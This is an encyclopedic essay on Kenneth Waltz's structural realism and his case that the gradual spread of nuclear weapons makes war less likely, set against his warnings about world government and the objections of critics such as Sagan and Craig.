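# Kenneth Waltz on the Spread of Nuclear Weapons and the Danger of World Government

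## Waltz and the system of states without a government

Kenneth Waltz (1924–2013) was an American political scientist who founded structural realism, a theory of how states behave when no higher authority governs them. He thought the slow spread of nuclear weapons to more states would make war less likely, and that an attempt to set up a world government would invite a worldwide civil war.

Waltz warned against world government in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) and made the case for nuclear spread in a 1981 paper that does not discuss world government. Many people who fear nuclear war take the opposite positions. They want to keep the weapons in few hands and, if possible, put them under one authority. Because Waltz made the two arguments separately, anyone who weighs the danger of nuclear spread against that of world government on his behalf is partly reconstructing his view.

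Waltz grew up in Ann Arbor, Michigan. He served in the US Army in the Pacific during the Second World War and again during the Korean War, and received his doctorate from Columbia University in 1954. He taught at Swarthmore, Brandeis and, from 1971, the University of California, Berkeley, and returned to Columbia in 1997. His first interest was political philosophy, but he moved to international politics, partly because it had academic jobs and partly because his adviser, William T. R. Fox, pressed him to. His early work draws heavily on Rousseau, Kant and Spinoza.

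### Three places to look for the causes of war

In the spring of 1951, while cramming for his oral examinations in a Columbia library, Waltz could not see why authors writing on the same subject kept contradicting each other. He concluded that they were looking for causes in different places. In *Man, the State, and War*, Waltz (1959) sorted explanations of war into three "images", a word his wife suggested in place of "levels of analysis".

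The first image places the cause of war in human nature. Augustine, Luther and Spinoza all held some version of the view that wars happen because people are proud or ruled by passion. The second image places the cause in the character of particular states. Richard Cobden, the Victorian free-trader, blamed despotisms and expected self-governing peoples to keep the peace. Woodrow Wilson thought much the same, and many socialists made a similar argument but blamed capitalism. In the third image, the cause is the system of states itself, in which each government pursues its own interests and none can appeal to a higher power for protection.

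Each image suggests a different cure for war: better people, better states, or a government over the states. Waltz proposed testing a cure by asking whether people could carry it out, whether it addressed the cause its advocates had named, whether that cause was the important one or merely the most visible, and how the cure would affect other things people value. He used world government to illustrate the last test. Someone who believed that a world state would bring perpetual peace might also expect it to be a tyranny, and could sensibly prefer separate states with a constant danger of war.

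Waltz favoured the third image mostly because the causes named in the other two keep changing, while war keeps recurring. He wrote that the Soviet Union might be the greatest threat to peace in 1959, but it had existed for decades and war for centuries. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988), he extended the point to tribes, petty principalities, empires, nations and street gangs, all of which have fought. The explanation for war's recurrence must be something these groups share, and they all have no authority above them to stop the fighting.

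Waltz distinguished between "efficient" and "permissive" causes. A man robs a bank because he wants money and is somewhat bold. His desire for money is the efficient cause. Weak policing is a permissive cause because it doesn't make him want the money, but it removes an obstacle, so there are more robberies. Waltz saw the lack of a government over states as a permissive cause of war. The best-known sentence of the book, a summary of Rousseau, makes this point: "wars occur because there is nothing to prevent them".

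There are two further arguments against trying to end war by improving people or states. First, improving only some of the parties can backfire. Waltz's example was the 1930s, when the Western democracies grew more inclined to peace and Hitler grew more belligerent. Second, state A may attack state B because it fears B will be too strong to handle in ten years, even if neither government is wicked or foolish. The lack of a higher authority, the permissive cause of war, then also produces the efficient cause, A's fear, since A would have much less to fear if some authority could restrain B.

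The third image explains why war is always possible, but to explain why Austria-Hungary went to war in 1914, one has to look at particular leaders and states. Waltz did not present the third image as sufficient on its own. This limit matters because some of his readers have taken him to be predicting that a third world war must come.

### States as firms

Waltz said that his 1959 book laid the foundation for a theory but was not quite one itself. He presented the theory twenty years later in *Theory of International Politics*, which starts by contrasting two ways of arranging political life. Within a state there is hierarchy. Some parts have authority over others, and a citizen who has been wronged can go to the police or a court. Among states there is anarchy, which in this literature means only the absence of any authority above them, not disorder. An anarchic system can be quiet for decades,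 but a state under attack cannot rely on anyone to help, so each must provide for its own security. Waltz called this condition self-help.

Waltz borrowed his method from economics. An economist can predict much of how firms in a competitive market will behave by assuming only that they want to stay in business, without knowing anything about their owners. Firms that ignore their costs tend to fail, and the survivors come to resemble one another though nobody has ordered them to. Waltz likewise treated states as single actors that want at least to survive. A state that neglects its defences risks its neighbours taking advantage, so governments with very different constitutions and ideologies end up behaving similarly. They arm, watch each other, and combine against any state that looks too strong.

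The comparison also marks what the theory leaves out. A theory of markets does not predict what a given firm's board will decide on a given day, and Waltz made no claim to predict the foreign policy of a given state. (The likeness is imperfect in another way too. Real markets mostly sit inside a hierarchy, with courts to enforce contracts. The system of states has no such thing.)

Without a government above them, states grow suspicious of one another even when they would rather be left alone. When one state buys weapons to defend itself, its neighbour becomes less safe and buys weapons too, which convinces the first state that it was right to worry. Scholars call this the security dilemma. A lust for power would also produce this tension, but Waltz argues that the tension can arise without it.

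Systems of states differ in their number of great powers, much as markets differ in their number of large firms. A system with two great powers is bipolar, and one with three or more is multipolar. Waltz thought bipolar systems were safer, based on the history of alliances. In 1914 Germany could not risk losing Austria-Hungary as an ally, nor could Russia risk losing France, so the more reckless partner in each alliance could drag the other into war. When Britain and France attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal in 1956, the United States could publicly disown them and put financial pressure on Britain because its own safety did not depend on theirs.

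The characteristic danger of a multipolar world is therefore miscalculation, as when a government hopes that its enemies will fail to unite. With two powers the danger is overreaction, because each treats every event as the other's doing. Waltz judged overreaction the lesser evil, since at worst it leads to spending on unneeded arms and "possibly the fighting of limited wars". He passes too quickly over such wars, which included Korea and Vietnam. They seem the lesser evil only when compared with a war between the superpowers, which is the comparison he had in mind.

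### If anarchy permits war, why keep it?

In Waltz's third image, wars happen because nothing prevents them. The obvious conclusion, he wrote in 1959, is that "world government is the remedy for world war", but he called this remedy unassailable in logic and "unattainable in practice".

His reasons at that stage were brief. Robert Maynard Hutchins, the American educator and world federalist, had declared world government necessary and therefore possible. Waltz answered that proving the need for an institution does not bring it into existence. He argued that individuals accept government because life without it is unbearable, whereas states survive without it, though badly and sometimes monstrously. The more varied a society is, the more force it takes to hold it together, and a world government would have to hold together all of mankind. A weak world government would turn international wars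 into civil ones, and a strong one might mean "uniting and living a life worse than death". In 1979 he made civil war the centre of his case.

Waltz's reasoning looks vulnerable at one step, his claim that anarchy among states had not "so far" made life impossible. Hydrogen bombs might change that. If they did, states would be in the position of individuals in Hobbes or Rousseau, with the same motive to submit to a common power, and the case for world government would be much stronger. Waltz's later view of nuclear weapons can be read as answering this problem, since it implies that states can survive anarchy even with such weapons. This link is a reconstruction, but it is the main reason to study his two conclusions together.

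Waltz did not think milder remedies would work either. Viotti's intellectual biography, *Kenneth Waltz*, recounts that in the 1970s he disputed the idea that growing economic interdependence would pacify relations between states, observing that interdependence in Europe had been at a high point just before the First World War. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), Waltz granted that democracies rarely fight one another but doubted that democracy was the reason. Britain and France came close to war over Fashoda, in the Sudan, in 1898, and he thought fear of Germany did more to restrain them than their constitutions did. Friendly states may later become enemies, and with no outside authority, neither can be sure of the other.

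### Some terms from nuclear strategy

Waltz's argument about nuclear weapons relies on the distinction between defence and deterrence. Defence dissuades an attacker by making success difficult, as a fortress does, while deterrence dissuades by threatening punishment. A country that cannot stop a single incoming missile may therefore still deter an attack if it can destroy the attacker's cities afterwards.

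A state can retaliate after a nuclear attack only if enough of its own nuclear force survives. A force that would survive in this way is called a second-strike force. A nuclear state (any state that has nuclear weapons, whether or not it admits it) without such a force may tempt a rival to attack early. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from growing stronger, and the attacker has time to choose when to launch it. A pre-emptive attack aims to forestall a strike that the attacker believes is about to come, so it happens in crises, when leaders have little time and poor information.

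Waltz preferred the word "spread" for the acquisition of nuclear weapons by more states, which most writers call "proliferation".

### How Waltz changed his mind

In 1959 Waltz rejected the idea that new weapons could end war. He wrote that every major advance in arms had led someone to predict this, as Alfred Nobel did for dynamite and Benjamin Franklin for the balloon. Someone had probably predicted the end of tribal warfare when the spear was introduced, and someone else when its tip was first poisoned. All of these predictions had been wrong. Waltz also considered hydrogen bombs, and allowed that Churchill might be right to hope for a "temporary truce" out of mutual terror. But a momentary lead in the arms race might tempt one side to strike while it could, and the more frightened that side was, the greater the temptation. Fear of the big weapons might also produce a series of smaller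 wars.

Waltz's position had changed somewhat by 1979. In *The normative problem of nuclear war in the thought of Kenneth Waltz*, Campbell Craig (2025) finds that he then credited the peace between the superpowers chiefly to bipolarity and saw the prospect of nuclear catastrophe as a reinforcement. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981), Waltz reversed the order, making fear of nuclear war the main cause of peace among the great powers, and argued that nuclear weapons would bring the same benefit to states that did not yet have them. His reasoning was that governments are unsure whether they will win a conventional war, but unsure whether their countries will survive a nuclear one. In 1988 he wrote that the probability of major war among nuclear states "approaches zero".

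Waltz gave his own reason in 2009, in a remark quoted in an essay on the website E-IR. He had come to see nuclear weapons as "the best peace-keeping weapons the world has ever known", and he pointed to the longest peace among major powers in modern history. So he was persuaded wholly or largely by experience. But in 1981 that experience fitted either of his explanations, bipolarity or nuclear weapons. The two had arrived within a few years of each other, so three decades without a great-power war could not show which was responsible.

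Craig thinks the change puts the theory's logic in danger. He reads Waltz in 1959 as committed to the view that anarchy would sooner or later produce a major war, which now meant a nuclear one, whatever anybody wished. The political scientist David Singer, who reviewed the book when it appeared, also felt that it made a third world war seem inevitable. But the book treats anarchy as a permissive cause, which makes war possible at any time without making it certain, and Waltz made his forecast of recurring war conditional on "the absence of tremendous changes" in people and states. He later classed nuclear weapons as such a change, located in the states and not in the structure. In 2000 he called their introduction perhaps the greatest such change in history, but still insisted that international politics remained a self-help arena.

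He did, however, reverse a judgement of fact. In 1959 he expected a shifting balance of terror to tempt the side that was briefly ahead. In 1988 he held that once both sides have second-strike forces, neither can be ahead in any way that matters, because extra warheads give neither an advantage. This removes the old worry only where such forces exist, so much of his case for the spread of nuclear weapons depends on whether small and new nuclear states will have them.

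Waltz's later writing gave advice more openly. According to Craig, "Nuclear Myths and Political Realities" (1990) rested on the idea that everyone, from heads of government to the man in the street, can see that nuclear war would be a catastrophe. From 1995 Waltz debated the spread of nuclear weapons in print with Scott Sagan, a political scientist who expected military organisations to blunder into the wars that deterrence was supposed to prevent. In 2012, the year before he died, Waltz published "Why Iran Should Get the Bomb" in *Foreign Affairs*, urging the United States to stop trying to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons.

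In 2004 Waltz dismissed critics who wanted moral considerations in his theory, saying that one might as well add to the theory of gravity a warning against falling off tall buildings. Craig replies that Waltz had himself been issuing that kind of warning about nuclear war for a quarter of a century. He argues that such advice can make no difference if, as Waltz's theory holds, the system decides the outcome, though he does not blame Waltz for giving it.

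## How nuclear weapons discourage war between states that have them

Waltz (1981) argues in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* that nuclear weapons help states stay safe and do little for attackers. He credits the political scientist Robert Jervis with the reasoning behind this view. A weapon makes war less likely if it lets a state keep itself safe without attacking anyone, but more likely if it favours attack or blackmail, and more so as more states get it. Waltz uses the example of Germany and France before 1914, which both planned to open a war by attacking and neglected their defences. France wanted Alsace-Lorraine back and could get it no other way. Germany, with France on one side and Russia on the other, thought it would be safe only if it beat France before Russia could mobilise.

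### Four reasons not to attack

His first reason is that an attacker can safely take only small prizes from a nuclear state, and few governments will risk a nuclear war for those. An attacker can still fight such a state, but the more it tries to take, and the closer it comes to taking it, the more it invites nuclear retaliation. Success therefore puts the attacker in greater danger, whereas in an ordinary war it would make the attacker safer.

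Second, leaders take more care when a mistake would do more damage. In 1853 and 1854, Britain and France expected an easy victory over Russia that would bring them some prestige abroad and popularity at home. They blundered into the Crimean War with little information, pandered to a public that wanted to fight, and never worked out what they wanted their threats to make Russia do. Waltz contrasts this with the caution of Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, after the Soviet Union had put nuclear missiles in Cuba.

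The comparison favors Waltz's case because it sets one of the most careless decisions of the nineteenth century beside a famously careful one. Britain and France drew back from war at Fashoda in 1898, before nuclear weapons existed. And not everyone in 1962 was as cautious as Waltz suggests. The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a review of the book in which Waltz debated Scott Sagan, points out that the Americans accepted a showdown over Cuba even though their secretary of state, Dean Rusk, said at the outset that it "could well lead to general war". The reviewer thinks that without a settlement the United States would probably have invaded the island at the end of October, even though it believed some of the missiles there would be operational by then. Fear of retaliation restrained Kennedy, but it did not rule out steps that might have led to war.

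Waltz's third reason is that a state with a nuclear deterrent needs land less. A country that relies on conventional defence wants room to retreat and buffers between itself and its enemies, and it may conquer its neighbours to get them. A nuclear state's ability to destroy an attacker's cities does not depend on where the border runs. Waltz rightly claims only that this removes "a major cause of war", since other causes remain. If Germany and France had both been nuclear powers in 1914, Germany would have lost its military reason for striking first, but France would still have wanted Alsace-Lorraine.

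The fourth reason is that people usually care more about keeping their own territory than others care about taking it. A would-be attacker knows this, so it expects the victim to be more willing to use its weapons. Waltz calls this the "balance of resolve", a phrase he borrows from Glenn Snyder, another theorist of deterrence. Waltz thought that between states with second-strike forces, what counts is which side has more at stake.

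### Foreseeing the damage

Many wars begin because somebody misjudges how they will go. Waltz quotes the sociologist Georg Simmel, who observed that knowing exactly how strong each side is would be the best way to prevent a fight, but that often only the fight reveals this. In 1914 neither Germany nor France tried very hard to avoid a general war. Each hoped to win, although it believed the forces were about evenly matched.

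Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 depended on a longer series of hopes. Japan would seize enough resources to go on conquering China, then defend a limited perimeter. Germany would defeat the Soviet Union and dominate Europe, which would keep Britain and the United States busy. After a year or two of defensive war, the Americans would lose the will to fight and accept a compromise in Asia. Each of these events was possible, but they were unlikely to all happen. Waltz thought governments take such gambles because they expect any defeat to be distant and to do only limited harm.

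Waltz argued that a government facing a nuclear state doesn't need a close estimate of the two sides' forces. It can expect to lose at least as many cities as the enemy can deliver warheads. Its estimate may be wrong, but a government wondering whether it would lose two cities or ten is no longer looking for ways to win. New technology is also less unsettling than it used to be. The guns of Britain's *Dreadnought*, launched in 1906, made older battleships obsolete. A new missile doesn't do this to older missiles, because missiles don't fight each other and only have to survive an enemy missile attack. Waltz allowed one exception, a breakthrough in missile defence.

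Waltz argued that a country fighting with conventional weapons can hope that its own army will limit the damage, while a country under nuclear attack depends mainly on the attacker's restraint. He was replying to strategists who had compared the likely deaths in a nuclear war with Soviet losses in the Second World War, as if to show that a country could survive one. As the strategist Thomas Schelling put it, victory is "no longer a prerequisite for hurting the enemy". Early in the twentieth century, Norman Angell had argued that wars would not happen because they did not pay. Waltz thought Angell was wrong at the time, since Germans had recently founded a state by fighting three short wars, but would be broadly right about nuclear states because of the damage they could do to each other.

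This argument has a gap. A government can easily foresee the damage that retaliation would do, but whether retaliation will come is harder to foresee because it depends on what another government decides. Japan's leaders in 1941 were betting mostly on what Americans would put up with, and the enemy of a nuclear state can still make a similar bet.

### A worked example

A simple calculation illustrates why Waltz thought it would be a bad bet. The formula is not his. He saw little value in such calculations and quoted with approval Patrick Morgan's remark that trying to "compute" the cost of a nuclear war misses the point.

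Suppose an attacker will gain G if its victim does not retaliate and lose L if it does. Call the probability of retaliation r, and count staying at peace as zero. The attacker's expected result is then (1 − r)G − rL, and attacking does not pay once

r > G / (G + L).

Suppose the gain from a successful attack is 1. If the loss from retaliation is 2, as it might be in a conventional war that goes badly, attacking is a reasonable gamble as long as the risk of that loss is below one in three. A government that puts the risk at one in four can therefore reasonably attack. If the loss is 1,000, the threshold falls to about one in a thousand, so the attacker has to be more than 99.9 per cent sure that the victim will not retaliate. No general or intelligence service can honestly claim to be that sure. Waltz argued, without using numbers, that a country in a conventional world can sensibly attack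 if success is probable, but in a nuclear world only if success is certain.

Each of his four reasons affects a term in the formula. Demanding more raises r, as does the defender's attachment to its own land. The destructiveness of the weapons raises L. G is smaller for a state that no longer needs territory for its security.

The argument is weakest where the formula assumes that the attacker loses nothing by staying at peace. A government that expects disaster even if it stays at peace is much harder to deter. If peace will bring it a loss of C, the threshold rises to (G + C)/(G + L). With a gain of 1, a loss of 1,000 from retaliation and a loss of 500 from peace, attacking makes sense unless the chance of retaliation is above about one in two.

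Albert Wohlstetter, an American strategist, had imagined such a case, in which Soviet leaders facing defeat in a peripheral war, the loss of key satellite states, a revolt that might spread to Russia, or an American attack might decide that waiting was riskier than striking first. Waltz found this absurd. He argued that defeat in a peripheral war is embarrassing but not disastrous, and that no regime can save itself by attacking a country able to destroy it. He also complained that such scenarios ignore what other states would do. He expected them to be very careful not to provoke a nuclear state in trouble.

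Waltz thought that Hitler's calculations up to 1939 were realistic, and that the prospect of massive destruction in Germany would almost surely have deterred him too. In 1945 Hitler might well have fired nuclear weapons whatever the consequences. But a ruler can lose his authority in defeat (Hitler apparently ordered gas warfare early that year, and nobody carried out the order), and in a nuclear world the Allies would not have pressed him that far. Nobody can demand the unconditional surrender of a nuclear state. This is sensible advice for the winning side, but it helps less when a regime is collapsing for reasons of its own, because its enemies cannot stop the collapse by limiting their demands.

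### Who is the attacker?

The calculation also assumes that one state is deciding whether to attack while the other waits to see. The reviewer in The National Interest thinks this is the central mistake in Waltz's argument. It is hard to say whether Germany started the First World War by invading Belgium or Russia did by mobilising first. In 1939 Hitler wanted Britain to back down over Poland and did not intend to start a war with it at that point. Britain did not want a war either. They fought because neither would give way and each hoped the other would.

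If both states had possessed nuclear weapons, it is not obvious which of them the weapons would have deterred. Each side in such a dispute fears war, but it knows that the other does too and can try to exploit that fear. A government that believed Waltz might threaten freely, confident that its opponent would yield. If both governments believed him, neither would yield. Rusk said in 1961 that one of the quickest ways to have a nuclear war was for each side to be persuaded that neither would fight. Schelling called such confrontations "contests in risk-taking", and the reviewer fears that they reward whoever is more reckless.

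Waltz's partial answer was that nuclear threats are a poor way to change the status quo. In his view they had worked only in unusual conditions. Truman's threats may have helped get Soviet troops out of Azerbaijan in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. Eisenhower's may have helped end the Korean War in 1953, when a threat to escalate was plausible because Americans had already fought and died there. In January 1954 his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, seemed to threaten massive retaliation against much smaller provocations. The Vietnamese communists still besieged and took the French base at Dien Bien Phu that spring.

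A contest in risk-taking has a predictable winner when one side plainly cares more than the other. Waltz's four reasons don't settle the harder cases, where both sides care a great deal and each thinks of itself as the defender, as in 1939.

The reviewer also points to Soviet policy after the first Soviet atomic test in 1949. It should have softened if nuclear weapons made their owners cautious, but it hardened, and the winter of 1950–51 was among the worst periods of the Cold War. The reviewer has no doubt that the atomic test and the harder policy were connected. This is only one case, though, and the communist victory in China in 1949 would also have encouraged Moscow.

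### Why would anyone retaliate?

If deterrence fails and a state's cities are attacked, it may be rational for its leaders not to retaliate, even though they had promised to. Retaliation would not bring back the dead, and the enemy might respond by launching more warheads. A ruthless attacker who foresees this may conclude that the threat is a bluff. This worry was not new, but it became prominent in the United States in the mid-1970s, as the Soviet arsenal approached the size of the American one.

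Waltz thought that deterrence depends on the attacker's risk, and that people who asked why the victim would retaliate were wrongly focusing on the victim's doubts. The attacker only has to believe that the victim might retaliate. In the worked example with a loss of 1,000, attacking would be a terrible bet even if the victim were 99 per cent certain to hold back.

Waltz drew on Schelling's idea of "the threat that leaves something to chance". A government can deter an attack without convincing anyone that it would calmly choose mutual destruction, because nobody can be sure what frightened or furious leaders will do once a war has started. As Waltz put it, no state can bet heavily on another state's being rational.

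Waltz also liked that Bernard Brodie, an early scholar of nuclear strategy, avoided the word "rational". Brodie asked how governments in fact behave when they face awesome dangers, and answered "very carefully". He had already seen in 1946 that nuclear weapons changed the military's purpose. *Rethinking the "Nuclear Revolution"*, by Stephen Walt, quotes his statement that the military's chief purpose had until then been to win wars, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them".

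Waltz concluded that nuclear peace requires only that rulers dislike running catastrophic risks, not that they be rational. The distinction is smaller than he suggests. Sagan notes in *More Will Be Worse* that Waltz elsewhere accepted that this sensitivity to costs could be called "an assumption of rationality" for convenience.

Still, Waltz's reply to the original puzzle seems right. An attacker would be mad to risk its cities on the assumption that the victim would be too sensible to retaliate. But a threat that leaves something to chance works only if events really could get out of control, and a world that relies on such threats runs that risk in every serious crisis.

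### What deterrence does not cover

Waltz did not think that nuclear weapons prevent all fighting. A threat of retaliation is believable when the interest at stake is vital and the other side can see that it is. In other cases, the chance of retaliation may be so low that even the prospect of an enormous loss does not deter an attack. If that chance is one in ten thousand, an attacker with 1,000 to lose and 1 to gain comes out ahead on average.

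The clearest gap in nuclear deterrence is where a great power's interests are marginal. Before North Korea invaded the South in 1950, several senior Americans, including Secretary of State Dean Acheson and General Douglas MacArthur, had explicitly left South Korea outside the American defence perimeter. The United States later fought for years in South-East Asia without a nuclear crisis because, in Waltz's view, winning or losing there would not have changed the balance between the superpowers. He wrote, "One can fight without fearing escalation only where little is at stake".

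Both superpowers behaved more cautiously in the middle of Europe. When Hungarians rebelled in October 1956, Dulles assured the Soviet Union that the United States would not interfere. Soviet pressure on Berlin was tentative and reversible. There had not been even a skirmish along the long border between Eastern and Western Europe since 1945, although earlier borders in the region had been unstable.

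Waltz found the American promise to protect Western Europe more believable than many Europeans did. He argued that the United States cared more about Western Europe than the Soviet Union did, and that it "might well retaliate" for a major attack on a NATO country. By his logic, the possibility of retaliation was enough to deter such an attack.

A nuclear state's promise to protect an ally is less effective if the ally is unstable. If the main threat to a government comes from factions inside the country, an outside power may back one of them despite any nuclear threat. Deterrence works only when the threat is an attack from outside, because the protector would then have both a reason to retaliate and a target.

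Nuclear weapons also do little to protect disputed land. Waltz quotes Steven Rosen, who found it hard to imagine Israel "committing national suicide" to hold on to Hebron or Mount Hermon. An Israeli nuclear force could protect Israel's recognised territory, but Israel would still need soldiers to defend the land it had occupied. Waltz used this to explain why Israel was still spending heavily on its army, even though most authorities believed it had nuclear weapons or was close to having them, and such weapons are supposed to let a country save money on conventional arms. He concluded that a state that wants a credible deterrent must be moderate in its territorial claims.

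He was less consistent about this limit when he wrote about South Asia. Kashmir, which India and Pakistan both claim, is the sort of place he had said a deterrent does not cover. Yet Hanft's *Rationality and Nuclear Weapons* quotes him as saying that the two countries can no longer fight even a conventional war over it. In The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?* he again pointed to the peace between them despite the bloodshed in Kashmir. The positions can be reconciled if fear that a war in Kashmir would spread to their undisputed territory deters both countries. In that case, less fighting falls outside deterrence than seemed to in 1981, but the limit is much harder to locate in advance.

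These exceptions are broad, because most of the wars that the superpowers fought or sponsored after 1945 took place in peripheral, unstable or disputed countries. Waltz's claim is therefore about large attacks on things a nuclear state plainly values. Some later scholars have worried that safety from such attacks makes smaller wars more tempting.

### If deterrence fails

Many people who accept all this still oppose the spread of nuclear weapons, because a single war that deterrence failed to prevent might kill everybody. Waltz (1990) argues in *Nuclear Myths and Political Realities* that two misguided beliefs have given nuclear weapons a bad name. These are that deterrence is highly problematic and that its breakdown "would mean Armageddon".

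Waltz had explained in 1981 why he rejected the second belief. He argued that countries able to annihilate each other do not have to do so when deterrence fails, because the risk of annihilation would give leaders the strongest possible motive to keep a war under control. If the Soviet Union attacked Western Europe, he expected the United States to strike military targets first, then industry, then cities, threatening worse with each strike. He thought that "a few judiciously delivered warheads" would probably make everybody more cautious and bring rapid de-escalation. He also thought that using very small warheads early on the battlefield might stop a war from growing. NATO planned to fight with conventional weapons for as long as it could, and Waltz feared that it would then use nuclear weapons only when it was already losing, with more destruction and no better prospect of success.

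Waltz distinguished deterring an attack by threatening punishment from planning to win a nuclear war, which some American officials were then considering. A state that only wants to punish an attack can stop when the attack does, while a state fighting to win has no obvious place to stop short of victory. The punishment need only outweigh what the attacker hoped to gain.

The reviewer in The National Interest objects that Waltz gives no evidence for any of this. A country that has just lost a city to a "judicious" warhead is as likely to retaliate in kind, or to escalate, as it is to become more cautious. American presidents' private remarks were not reassuring either. Eisenhower held that once a nuclear exchange had begun, the United States "could not stop" until it had "finished off the enemy". He thought a force so terrible could not be applied meticulously. Kennedy seemed to assume that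 a war in Europe would force him to use nuclear weapons.

This is good evidence about the 1950s and early 1960s, when American leaders believed that a fast and heavy first strike might spare their country the worst damage. According to the reviewer, that advantage was gone by late 1963. Waltz's argument is stronger for the years after that, because an all-out strike could no longer save American cities and a president had much less reason to order one. But the Soviet Union already had a small nuclear force when Eisenhower was president, and Waltz held that a small force deters as well as a large one. If so, that force should have made Eisenhower consider restraint, and it apparently did not.

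Waltz usually answered evidence of this kind by saying that plans are not decisions. He expected presidents and party chairmen to hold back when they had to decide, whatever their staffs had prepared. Craig observes that this let him disregard official policy entirely. It also let him dismiss the question of what a state should do after a limited nuclear strike, because he thought nobody would launch one. That prediction may be fair, but it doesn't help a state decide how to respond if such a strike occurs.

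A government hit by a limited strike could also misread its purpose. West Berlin lay deep inside East Germany, and Western planners had to ask what the president would do if the Warsaw Pact destroyed an American division on the road to the city. Schelling wrote Kennedy a memo on this problem, advising against an early threat of all-out nuclear attack. According to Texas National Security Review's *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution 30 Years Later*, some read the memo as advice about signalling resolve and others as a case for limited nuclear options. If scholars cannot agree on whether the memo describes a message or a way of fighting, a government under attack, with minutes to decide and perhaps damaged communications, could easily mistake one for the other. Waltz shows that both sides would want to stop, but he does not explain how each would learn that the other wanted to.

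Waltz also writes that soldiers would hesitate to use nuclear weapons first because "nobody knows what happens after the first city is hit", but he seems to know fairly well when he explains why a nuclear war would stay small. In the worked example, if leaders came to expect that a nuclear war would end after a few warheads, their estimate of L might fall from 1,000 to 20, and the threshold would rise from one in a thousand to about one in twenty. Believing his reassurance would therefore make them less afraid to start a nuclear war. Waltz could reply that losing two cities is enough to deter anybody, and for most prizes he would be right. He could also cite Brodie, who said that "the prediction is more important than the fact", and argue that leaders are deterred because they can't rule out the worst, even if it is unlikely. That is consistent, but only while leaders still fear an outcome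 that Waltz tells them not to expect.

Waltz was not alone in expecting that a nuclear war would stay small. Hudson Institute's *Twelve Nonissues and Twelve Almost Nonissues* predicts that somebody will use nuclear weapons in the next hundred years, and that the use is much more likely to be "small and limited" than unconstrained, but it presents this openly as a guess. It probably can't be more than that, because nobody has ever used nuclear weapons against an enemy that also had them, as FPRI's *The Role of Nuclear Weapons in International Politics* (2009) notes. Waltz could support his case for deterrence with decades in which the superpowers did not fight, but he could support his claim about de-escalation only with an argument about what frightened leaders would want.

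## Why Waltz trusted small and new nuclear forces

In 1981 the United States and the Soviet Union each had thousands of nuclear warheads, and neither could hope to destroy all of the other's in a surprise attack. A country with ten bombs is less secure, because fear of retaliation will protect it only if its enemies believe some of the ten would survive.

Waltz set three requirements for a deterrent force. Part of the force must appear able to survive an attack and strike back. The force must not depend on firing early to survive, because an alarm may be false. And its weapons must not go off by accident or without authority. He expected new nuclear states to meet all three, since nobody wants "vulnerable, hair-trigger, accident-prone forces". But states often fail to get what they want, and much of Sagan's disagreement with Waltz was about accidents and unauthorised use. Whether a force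 can survive an attack depends more on what an enemy can find and hit than on what its owner wants.

### Hiding ten bombs

Nuclear weapons are fairly small and light, so they are easy to hide and move. Early in the nuclear age, people worried that an enemy might leave atomic bombs in packing cases in ships' holds. By 1981 they worried that terrorists would steal warheads and hide them. Waltz asked why states should be unable to hide weapons if everybody thought terrorists could. He didn't think a new nuclear state needed advanced missiles, since a truck could carry a bomb in from a neighbouring country.

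Waltz imagined a state with ten real weapons and ten dummies, which lets other countries infer that it has more. To disarm this state, an attacker would have to know for certain how many weapons there were, where each one was, and that nobody would move or fire them before the attack arrived. In 1962 the US Tactical Air Command promised that an air strike would destroy 90 per cent of the Soviet missiles in Cuba but would not guarantee 100 per cent. Waltz doubted that military advisers could promise complete success when the penalty for a slight error might be so heavy.

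Waltz also thought that a country needed only a few surviving nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary for most of the 1960s, held that deterring the Soviet Union required the ability to destroy a fifth to a quarter of its population and half to two-thirds of its industry. Waltz called American estimates of this kind absurdly high. He asked whether Libya would try to destroy Israel's nuclear weapons if two surviving bombs might fall on Tripoli and Benghazi.

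His hardest case was China's small force facing the Soviet Union. A 1979 study by Justin Galen (a pseudonym) credited China with 120 to 160 missiles of doubtful reliability and accuracy and 80 obsolete bombers. Galen thought the Soviet Union had almost certainly located virtually all of them. Waltz replied that virtually all was not enough. A major attack on the ten largest Soviet cities would destroy a quarter of the country's industrial capacity, and he could think of no objective worth risking Vladivostok, Novosibirsk and Tomsk, when Soviet leaders could not be sure that Moscow would survive either. The Soviet Union had considered striking China's early nuclear force but held back. This fits Waltz's view, although the prospect of a long war with the world's most populous country would have made Soviet leaders hesitate anyway.

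Waltz argued that a small nuclear state could hide its weapons without making them hard to control, because it would have only a few bombs to keep track of. He thought Americans believed otherwise because they were picturing an arsenal of thousands. A government that is confident some of its bombs will survive an attack can also wait to see whether an alarm is false.

### Better aim and better sensors

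Suppose an attacker has located all ten of a state's weapons and has a 0.9 chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. Its chance of destroying all ten is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. If a fairly small improvement in the attacker's weapons raises the chance of destroying each one to 0.99, the chance of destroying all ten rises to about 90 per cent.

Such improvements have already happened. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press (2017), in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, estimate that one warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened missile silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017. If each warhead succeeds or fails independently, an attacker would have needed 49 warheads for a 99 per cent chance of destroying one silo in 1985, but only two in 2017. Lieber and Press think a plausible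 "counterforce" strike, meaning an attack on an enemy's nuclear forces, could now eliminate as many as 200 silos.

A new nuclear state can hide its weapons and keep moving them instead of using silos, as Waltz expected, but Lieber and Press think this is getting harder too. In the Gulf War of 1991, the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. The United States has since acquired better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and commanders get the data faster. Submarines are not certain to stay hidden either, because for parts of the Cold War the Americans trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. But Lieber and Press grant that finding hidden weapons is still a major challenge and that a state can build a force that would survive an attack. They expect a widening gap between strong nuclear states, which can protect their own weapons while threatening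 other states' weapons, and weak ones.

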